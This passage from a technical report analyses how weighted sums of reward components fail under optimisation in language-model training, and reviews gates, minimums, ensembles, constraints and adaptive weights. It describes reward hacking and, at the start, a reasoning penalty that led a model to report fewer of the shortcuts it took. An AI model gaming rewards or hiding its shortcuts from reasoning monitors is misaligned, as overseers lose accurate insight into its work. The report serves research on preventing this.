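The designers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts and to report in its reasoning any that it took. The penalty didn't directly score whether the model took shortcuts, so that goal resembles the unscored $z$. The penalty worked more directly against the reporting goal, because it gave the model a higher reward for reporting less. An unscored feature falls only because it uses resources that a scored one could use.

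Researchers have classified pairs of rewards in which one scores the written reasoning and the other scores the final result. The two conflict if text that earns the first reward can't accurately describe the work that earns the second, which tends to make the reasoning less informative. They are orthogonal if the text can still be accurate, which has little effect, and aligned if writing the high-scoring text also improves the result, which tends to help. The accidental penalty conflicted with the task reward wherever a shortcut raised that reward, because accurately describing the work then lowered the total. Google cites this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

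## How errors in the component scores add up

The theorem that unscored features fall to their minimum assumes that the proxy measures the scored features perfectly. Real scores contain errors. For example, a judge may misread an answer, or a reward model may give higher scores to a confident tone. A search for the highest total tends to select responses whose scores are raised by these errors, so the winning response is usually worse than its score implies.

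### How much of a gain is real

Suppose that a proxy equals the true value $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and that both follow normal distributions. If an outcome scores one point above average, its expected true value is above average by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this formula to describe regressional Goodhart. With both variances equal to 1, half of any apparent gain is real.

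Now average two such proxies for the same true value. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average error is $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$, and the real share rises to $1/1.5$, or two thirds. If the two errors are always identical, averaging changes nothing and the share stays at half. With $K$ proxies and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of errors, the variance of the average error is $(1 + (K-1)\rho)/K$, which gives these shares:

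| Proxies averaged | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of proxies does better than two with independent errors.

A better proxy can show a smaller gain in score while producing a larger gain in true value. Picking the best of 16 responses by one proxy raises that proxy's score by 2.50 and the true value by 1.25. Picking by the average of two proxies with independent errors raises the average score by 2.16 and the true value by 1.44.

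This benefit requires both proxies to measure the same thing, and the components of a weighted sum usually don't. Suppose that two components measure different goals, and that all the true values and errors are independent with a variance of 1. The true part of the sum and the error each have a variance of 2, so half of the gain is real, as with one component. If the goals compete, with a correlation of −0.5 between their true values, those values partly cancel in the sum and the variance of the true part drops to 1. The errors are still independent, so their variance stays at 2 and only a third of the gain is real.

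### Why noisier components deserve less weight

In the earlier example, two proxies for the same true value have independent errors with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum equals the true value plus an error with variance $w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2$. Moving a little weight from the second proxy to the first raises the first term at a rate of $2w_1\sigma_1^2$ and lowers the second at a rate of $2w_2\sigma_2^2$. The error variance is smallest when these rates are equal, so each proxy's best weight is inversely proportional to its error variance.

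When two proxies have error variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and 56% of the gain is real. Using the first proxy alone gives 50%, and equal weights give 44%. Adding the noisier proxy therefore helps at a small weight but hurts at an equal one. If the two errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the noisier proxy is zero.

### Ranking links on Facebook

Social media feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, such as clicks, likes and shares. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each five times the weight of a like. Its staff later found that the high weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation and toxic content.

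Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, distinguish three factors in choosing the weight on a user behaviour. The first is value-faithfulness, meaning how much more often users show the behaviour towards an item they value than towards one they don't. The second is the noise in the system's predictions of the behaviour, and the third is how hard the behaviour is for producers to manipulate. They prove that the best weight for users is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the noise. A behaviour that is half as faithful as another but has a quarter of the variance should therefore get twice the weight.

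In the model, manipulation doesn't change which weights are best for users. Two producers with the same costs compete for the top place, so both put in the same effort and the ranking stays the same. That effort still leaves the producers worse off, so the weights that are best for them favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate. The result would change if the effort also improved the content, and it probably wouldn't hold if one producer could manipulate users at a lower cost than the other.

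Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they estimated weights for six reactions and used those weights to rank the next month's links that had at least 100,000 views.

| Weights | How they set them | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| User-optimal | Faithfulness divided by variance | Love, wow |
| Faithfulness only | Faithfulness | Love, like |
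| Facebook's | Five for each emoji reaction, one for a like | All five emoji reactions |

The user-optimal weights gave the highest user value, even though the second set was designed to maximise value alone. The top-ranked links under the user-optimal weights also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites than those under either alternative.

The result on user value is partly circular. Milli and colleagues assumed that a "love" reaction shows that a user values a link, and scored the other reactions by their correlation with it. The results on misinformation and site quality are stronger evidence because they rely on fact-checkers and expert ratings. All the comparisons use past data, so they don't show how users or publishers would have responded to the new weights.

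### Rare errors that decide the winner

Variance predicts the harm from errors well only if very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose one component measures quality perfectly, with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.99. A second component has a weight of 0.01 and nearly always scores 0, but a bug gives one response in a thousand a score between 1,000 and 10,000, regardless of quality. The bug adds at least 10 points to that response's total, more than any ordinary response can score.

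| Candidates | Chance that the bug picks the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1 |

Halving the second component's small weight would hardly help, because the bug would still add at least 5 points. Capping the component at 1 would solve the problem, since it could then add at most 0.01 points.

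In less artificial cases, the result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. Suppose that each outcome has a true value of either 0 (bad) or 1 (good), and that the search keeps only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold. To pass, a bad outcome needs an error one point larger than a good one does. The table shows how many times more likely a good outcome is to pass than a bad one.

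| Error distribution | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 10 | True value as the threshold keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 110 | 15,000 | Approaches its maximum |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off |
| Power law (exponent 3.5) | 1.7 | 1.3 | Falls back to the average |

If errors follow a power law, an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9, so a very high score gives little information about the true value. Power laws are heavy-tailed, meaning that their tails shrink more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. Giving a component a small weight makes its errors smaller but doesn't change the shape of their tail, so one heavy-tailed component can make the error of the whole sum heavy-tailed.

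In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove the results in the last two rows for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in the power-law case. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting much less than the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far less strict if good outcomes can be extreme too. In one example where both the true value and the error follow power laws, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million.

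In one simulation, a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift but has a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. Out of 100,000 candidate programs, the one with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the true objective, while the best scored 56,539.

These theorems assume that the size of an error doesn't depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and distinguish three outcomes:

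- Benign: the proxy stops distinguishing among the top candidates, but the true value still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the true value falls to its minimum.

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case where the proxy and the true value become negatively correlated among the top candidates.)

With normal distributions, the outcome is benign even if errors and true values are correlated, provided that the true value varies more than the error. But when Majka and El-Mhamdi paired a heavy-tailed error with a true value so that the worst outcomes tended to have the largest errors, the true value fell. It fell faster when the tail was lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict the outcome if the score's largest errors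 occur on bad responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the combination of several proxies to future work.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A KL penalty may not prevent this kind of failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to that model. If the heavy tail comes only from errors, such a policy may do no better than the starting model on the true objective.

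A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the starting model by very occasionally producing a response with an extreme score. Suppose that one response in a billion from the starting model scores 10,000 by mistake. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two responses. By contrast, if the errors are independent of the true value and not heavy-tailed, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value rise without limit, as long as the true value has no upper limit.

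The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will produce it. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of more than 13.

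Many components in this report's examples are scores between 0 and 1, which can't have heavy tails. The risk of heavy tails is greater for components without a cap, such as raw running times or share counts.

### Curves that rise and fall

If normal, independent errors were the only problem, the true value would always rise with the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the best-known evidence that it doesn't. The researchers used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

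With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the score peaked at 19 candidates, for example, it would return to its starting level at about 8,100. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

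In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", larger proxy models and more training data both improved the gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL distance from the starting model. The paper attributes the decline in gold scores mostly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation leads to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. The gold scores came from a model, so the results don't capture any difference between its preferences and people's.

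*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how the true objective can rise and then fall without any random error. For step-by-step decisions, the attainable behaviours again form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's is less than a right angle, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, which can lower the true objective while still raising the proxy. The weights in a composite score help to set the proxy's direction, and therefore which face training reaches.

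Such a drop occurred in 19.3% of experiments on small simulated environments. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, one can calculate when to stop optimising so that no drop occurs. Stopping at that point prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Correlation on ordinary behaviour

Designers often check a proxy by measuring how well it correlates with the true objective on ordinary outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by this correlation, measured on the behaviour of a base policy such as the model before training. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

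In all five environments, the proxy passed the correlation test, but training on it lowered the true reward. In the table of true rewards, higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
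| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty is on the chi-squared divergence, which increases much faster than the KL divergence when a policy does things that the base policy almost never does. It covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. This matters in the insulin simulation, where slightly smaller doses add up to dangerous glucose levels although each dose looks close to normal. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the penalty can weaken in proportion to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ as the correlation $r$ rises. The results in the table use the best penalty strength for each environment, which a designer couldn't identify without access to the true reward.

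In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train policies against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. These policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### Correlation between the components

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied composite rewards made up of several reward models, each covering a different aspect of text quality. They found that the correlation between components significantly affected when overoptimisation began, the point beyond which a higher score on each component no longer meant better text.

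The covariance formula for best-of-n shows one way that correlation can matter. Suppose that two components have standard deviations of 1 and equal weights, and that the first becomes unreliable once it is 1.5 points above its average. The number of candidates at which the winner's expected score reaches that point depends on the correlation between the components:

| Correlation between components | Candidates needed |
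|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 |
| 0 | 36 |
| −0.5 | about 450 |

When the components are positively correlated, selecting for one also raises the other, so both reach their limits sooner. A number of candidates that is safe for one pair of components may therefore be far too high for another, even if all the components are equally reliable. To address this, Moskovitz and colleagues propose constrained training that keeps each component within its useful range.

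### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and the simplest way to use one is to average the models' scores. This average is a weighted sum whose components are all meant to measure the same thing, so it should benefit most from errors cancelling out.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger reward model as the gold standard and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

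In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result from a single model. With noisy labels, the gold score still peaked and then declined under the plain average, but it didn't decline under the other two rules.

The average is less safe because one high score can outweigh several low ones. Suppose one response scores 1 with all five models, while another scores 10 with one model and 0 with the rest. The second has the higher average, 2 compared with 1, although four of the five models score the first higher. Ranking by the lowest score puts the first response ahead, as does subtracting half the variance from the average.

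In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both the benefit of averaging and its limit. It uses the same formula as Jiang and colleagues for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty. An error of +1 in the reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 2.7 if $\lambda$ is 1 and about 22,000 if $\lambda$ is 0.1. If five reward models are averaged and only one makes the error, the average is off by 0.2 and the factor at $\lambda = 0.1$ falls to about 7.4, but if all five make it, the factor is still about 22,000.

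Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training on its average reward gives results closer to those of training on the average over the whole population of such models. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. If the population's errors average out to zero, the limit is as good as training on the true objective. If the models share a bias, adding more of them brings the result closer to that of training on the biased reward. The paper connects this to "herding" in earlier experiments, where the models in an ensemble made the same mistakes.

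The guarantee is of little use for small ensembles when the KL penalty is weak. The worst-case bound includes a factor of up to $e^{2r_{\max}/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that factor is about 5 billion, so the square root wouldn't bring the bound down to a useful size with any realistic number of models. The paper also includes no experiments on ensembles.

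Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, so they probably shared many errors, including some from the reversed labels. Training each model on different labels, or starting from different pretrained models, might make the errors less correlated. If half of each model's error variance came from a shared source, as in the middle column of the first table, going from five models to twenty would raise the share of the gain that is real only from 63% to 66%.

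## Other ways to combine the scores

Averaging more reward models reduces errors in the scores, but it doesn't help when a sum of accurate scores rewards the wrong behaviour. In that case, designers can change the rule that combines the components, adjust the weights during training, or stop training before it does harm. Each option requires extra information, and sometimes the plain sum is the right choice.

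### When a weighted sum is the right rule

A weighted sum is right when the weights are real exchange rates, like the mineral prices in the mining example. It is also right when the designer is unsure which component is the true objective and weights each one by its probability. If there is a 60% chance that the true objective is $A$ and a 40% chance that it is $B$, the expected true value of an outcome is $0.6A + 0.4B$, so no other rule does better on average than maximising this sum.

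Stuart Armstrong's essay *When Goodharting is optimal* defends even the extreme outcomes that a weighted sum can select. In its example, a robot earns one candidate reward for each turn it spends on the left-hand square of a row and another for each turn on the right-hand square. The left-hand reward is slightly more probable, so the robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever. This can be fair even to someone who cares only about the right-hand square. If nobody knows yet which reward will turn out to be more probable, that person has an even chance of getting everything they want. They would do worse if the robot walked back and forth, because it earns nothing while crossing the middle.

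Armstrong argues that people fear such outcomes because they know things about their goals that the sum leaves out. He names several conditions under which the sum fails:

- The true objective may be missing from the candidates, or have too low a probability because it is more complicated than the others. He considers this the hardest problem to solve.
- Some components may be much easier to raise, so the optimiser puts its effort into those. He recommends rescaling the components.
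- The components may have diminishing returns, so that the first units of each are worth more than later ones.

Rescaling works for an optimiser that always finds the best outcome. It is less reliable in reinforcement learning, where Li and colleagues' models collapsed even when training normalised each reward separately.

Diminishing returns are easier to handle, because the designer can build them into the sum. On the straight front $A + B = 1$, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the plain sum is highest at $A = 1$ and $B = 0$. If the value of each component grows with its square root, that outcome is worth 0.60, while $A = 0.69$ and $B = 0.31$ is worth 0.72. Maximising $0.6\sqrt{A} + 0.4\sqrt{B}$ gives the second outcome. In Armstrong's example, even very slowly diminishing returns make the robot keep going back to both squares.

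One reader commented that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong guess would bring back a milder version of the problem. Armstrong suggested rescaling the candidate curves so that the one that diminishes most slowly doesn't dominate.

### Transforming each score before adding

One way to build in diminishing returns is a log-sigmoid transform, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). For two components, Li and colleagues write it as

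$$F = \ln \sigma(a(s_1 - c)) + \ln \sigma(a(s_2 - c)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each term rises steeply while its score is below $c$ and flattens out above it. The constant $a$ sets how sharp the bend is. Li and colleagues used $a = 4$ and $c = 0.5$. With those values, the transform changes the ranking of the three explanations from earlier, as does taking the lower of the two scores:

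| Explanation | Scores | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but unreadable | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Readable but empty | (0, 1) | 1.00 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Weak compromise | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.90 | −1.60 | 0.45 |

No weights could make the plain sum select the compromise, but both of the other rules rank it first. They also score each response before averaging, so alternating between the two extremes doesn't help.

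The transform makes no difference under GRPO if every score is 0 or 1. The total is then −4.25 for no successes, −2.25 for one and −0.25 for two. These values are evenly spaced, like the plain sum's 0, 1 and 2, so the advantages are the same. Li and colleagues ran the transform as a check, and the results matched the plain sum's apart from random variation.

### Taking the lowest score

The minimum does change the ranking of 0-or-1 scores. A response earns a point only if it satisfies every component, so a short wrong answer earns nothing. However, this does not rule out the takeovers described earlier, because three of Li and colleagues' four Qwen runs on mathematics that used the minimum still collapsed.

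But responses that meet every criterion can be very rare. Before training, only 0.3% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses were both correct and under 200 tokens. If all the problems were equally hard, only about 2% of groups of eight would contain such a response. In the other 98%, every response would score zero, even if some were correct, and the model would learn nothing from them. The sum at least rewards long correct answers in some groups.

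A response that does earn the point may be a lucky guess. The model trained on the minimum averaged nine tokens per response, and 20.5% of its responses were correct and short. Another method, described below, did better by the same rule, with 33.2% of responses correct and short.

With the negative-answer reward, the minimum gives credit only on the roughly 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. The larger model apparently generalised from those problems to the others, and 76.1% of its answers became negative. This didn't happen with the smaller model, but its final pass@4 was 0.387, compared with 0.481 for training on correctness alone.

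Taking the minimum of the scores worked better with Llama models on easier problems, where more responses could satisfy both components. Both models learned to reason within the 128-token target and kept their accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62. Both collapsed with the negative-answer reward, where responses again rarely satisfy both components.

### Gates

A gate gives credit for one component only if another is satisfied. Liu and colleagues write the general form as

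$$\tilde{s}_A = \begin{cases} s_A & \text{if } s_P \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_P$ is the primary component, $s_A$ is the auxiliary one and $t$ is a threshold. The optimiser then maximises $s_P + \tilde{s}_A$. Unlike the minimum, this rule still rewards a response that satisfies only the primary component.

The table compares the 7-billion-parameter mathematics runs with and without a gate that makes length credit depend on correctness. Each cell gives the share of responses that were correct, then the share of responses that exceeded 4,000 tokens.

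| Test | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| AMC | 83.8%, 0.6% | 82.9%, 8.6% | 84.0%, 0.3% | 85.9%, 3.8% |
| Olympiad Bench | 60.2%, 1.1% | 59.1%, 10.3% | 59.7%, 0.4% | 60.8%, 6.2% |
| MATH | 94.1%, 0.5% | 93.2%, 2.7% | 93.9%, 0.1% | 93.9%, 1.4% |

The gate made the models exceed the limit more often, especially on the hardest problems. Under GDPO, accuracy also rose on three of these four tests. Under GRPO, it rose only on AIME and fell slightly on the others, so a gate doesn't guarantee that longer responses will be more accurate.

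Some components don't need a gate. Liu and colleagues also trained a model to write programs, with a reward for the share of tests passed and a gated length reward. They then added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, this cut the share of buggy programs on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the pass rate hardly changed, going from 65.8% to 65.6%. On another benchmark, the pass rate fell by 3.3 points. This reward competes less with correctness than the length reward does, because code that crashes can't pass its tests.

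Li and colleagues put the gate into a single formula, which they call trust-anchored gating. With one auxiliary component, it is

$$F = s_P \, \frac{1 + \gamma s_A}{1 + \gamma}$$

and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. At $\gamma = 1$, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward gets the lowest possible score, so it never has a positive advantage. In their model of easy and hard responses, they prove that averaged GRPO training then settles on the hard response from any starting point, provided it sometimes succeeds and the easy one sometimes fails at the primary task.

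The gate also held up in training. The table gives pass@4 on held-out mathematics problems.

| Rule | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer | 4B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Floor on the auxiliary score | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

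With the brevity reward, the larger model's responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. On programming, the gate kept pass@4 within about 0.03 of the correctness-only score or slightly above it, and average running time fell by 11% to 14% when the auxiliary reward was speed. When correctness, brevity and negative answers were all rewarded, the larger model kept an accuracy of 0.452, compared with 0.018 for the plain sum.

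The size of the bonus made little difference. Li and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model with the brevity reward, and the model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%. GRPO's normalisation probably explains this, because it cancels the weight when all responses to a problem are correct. If all eight are correct and two are short, each short one has an advantage of 1.73 whatever the bonus. Without a gate, the weight also cancels on problems that the model never solves, where pressure to be brief does more harm.

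A gate doesn't entirely remove competition between the components, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. At $\gamma = 1$, 38.6% of the smaller model's responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone, although the gate never rewards such a response. The harm was greater for the Llama models, whose accuracy fell from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627 when brevity was rewarded through the gate.

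### Choosing the component to trust

A gate depends on choosing the right primary component. A designer usually knows which one that is, but Li and colleagues also propose a way to pick it automatically. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved:

$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{\text{KL}(\text{model trained on } s_k \,\|\, \text{starting model})}{\text{average response length}}$$

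The reward with the smallest drift becomes the "anchor", the component that controls the gate. The reasoning is that the starting model almost never takes a shortcut such as answering every problem with the same negative number, so a reward that makes the shortcut common moves the model a long way from where it started.

This method picked correctness in every setting Li and colleagues tested. On mathematics, the copies trained on an auxiliary reward drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far from the starting model as those trained on correctness, and on programming 12 to 21 times as far. The direction of the KL divergence matters. They measured it on responses from the trained copy, where the shortcuts show up. If they had measured it on the starting model's responses, the method would have chosen brevity over correctness for the larger model.

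These tests favoured the method, because the auxiliary rewards had obvious shortcuts and correctness did not. Small drift can also mean that a reward provides no training signal. If a score is the same for every response, it produces no advantages, so a model trained on it doesn't drift and the method would choose that score as the anchor. Li and colleagues also caution that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. Their method assumes that only one component deserves priority.

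### Thresholds and Lagrange multipliers

A designer may know what level of a component is good enough without knowing how to trade it for another. In that case, the designer can maximise the average of $s_1$ while requiring the average of $s_2$ to be at least $b$. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an adjustable weight on the constrained component. Training raises

$$s_1 + \lambda (s_2 - b)$$

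and updates the multiplier after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda - \alpha(\text{average } s_2 - b)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The weight rises while $s_2$ is too low and falls once it exceeds the threshold.

The threshold applies to the average, so individual responses can still be unbalanced. Suppose the designer requires an average readability of 0.45 in the example with three explanations. The best policy writes the readable but empty explanation 45% of the time and the thorough but unreadable one 55% of the time. This meets the threshold with an average thoroughness of 0.55, which is higher than the compromise's thoroughness score.

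Li and colleagues set such a floor at half of the responses, and all four Qwen runs collapsed. The brevity runs include the earlier case in which the auxiliary weight fell to zero without reversing the collapse. In the negative-answer runs, the threshold was too high. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers, so a model that gives negative answers half the time must get at least 45% of the problems wrong. The Llama models met the brevity floor with an accuracy above 0.6, but collapsed with the negative-answer floor. A floor on one component doesn't protect the others. A floor on correctness would be closer to what the designers wanted, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

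Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training instead uses thresholds as ceilings, holding each component near the point where overoptimisation begins. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this with proxies of three sizes and a larger gold reward model. The ceiling kept the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Two models with the same proxy score can therefore differ in quality, so a ceiling on the proxy can't prevent all the harm from overoptimisation.

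Multipliers can also make training unstable. The multiplier keeps growing while $s_2$ is below its threshold. By the time the model meets the threshold, the multiplier is too large and the model overshoots, so the multiplier falls and the cycle starts again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simpler two-player problem in which one variable climbs the function $xy$ and the other descends it. With a step size of $\alpha$, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, or about 1.17 at $\alpha = 0.6$, so the variables spiral outwards. The standard guarantee for such problems covers only the average over all the steps, whereas developers deploy the model from the last step.

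To fix this, they replace the multiplier's current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which predicts the next gradient by assuming it will change by the same amount as last time. They prove that a version of the method that also makes predictions for the policy approaches the best solution at a geometric rate. When a neural network represents the policy, this version approaches a neighbourhood of that solution instead. The proof requires bounded rewards, a KL penalty and a policy that satisfies every constraint by some margin.

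They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful subject to a safety constraint. The new method met the constraint and scored higher than the standard method on both helpfulness and safety. They deliberately chose large step sizes that destabilise the standard method, so the advantage may be smaller at ordinary step sizes. The evaluation used proxy reward and safety models, so it provides little evidence about errors in the proxies.

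### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues adjust every weight during training, giving more to components that are low, unstable or no longer improving. If component $i$ has a recent average of $m_i$, a spread of $\text{sd}_i$ and a recent change of $\Delta_i$, and $\bar{m}$ is the mean of all the averages, their default settings give it a priority of

$$U_i = \ln\bigl(1+e^{5(\bar{m}-m_i)}\bigr) \left(1+\frac{\text{sd}_i}{m_i}\right) \ln\bigl(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\bigr)$$

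The weights are proportional to these priorities and average 1. Suppose every score is 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.25, format and length each average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing. The weights are then 2.67 for accuracy and 0.17 for each of the others. The weighted sum is 0.33 for a short wrong answer in the right format, and 2.67 for a correct answer that fails the other two criteria. Under equal weights, the wrong answer would score twice as high as the correct one.

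For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, this made a large difference:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| More weight for low scores only | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

The gain in accuracy came with a loss of about 24 points on format and 25 on length. Fixed equal weights gave a higher plain average of the three scores, 75.4 compared with 66.8. Most people would still prefer the more accurate model, because correct answers matter more than format and length. But the formula doesn't include that preference, and it gives accuracy more weight here only because accuracy is the lowest score.

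In the task that rewards correct answers with citations, the method scored higher than fixed weights on both components. Llama-3.1-8B's average correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7, and its citation score rose from 81.0 to 85.4. Most of the gain in correctness came from one of the two question sets, where correctness rose from 14.8 to 65.3. In the open-ended task, where all the components already rose together, the average score improved by only about half a point.

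Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy on mathematics to between 56.3% and 57.1%. Starting with double weight on the accuracy signal and keeping that preference throughout gave 60.2%, no better than starting with equal weights.

A component can score low without being important. Before training, Li and colleagues' larger model gave correct answers in 4.8% of its responses and negative answers in 0.5%. Yuan and colleagues' formula would therefore start by giving the negative-answer reward about three times the weight of correctness. The weights would shift toward correctness as negative answers became common, but nobody has tested whether they would shift soon enough. Like fixed weights, adaptive weights cancel under GRPO when only one component varies within a group.

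### Changing the gradients instead of the scores

Another approach keeps a separate gradient for each component and removes the conflict between them before each step. Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). If two gradients are more than a right angle apart, it replaces the first with

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_2|^2}\, g_2$$

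which removes the part of $g_1$ that would lower the second component. It does the same for $g_2$, then adds the results.

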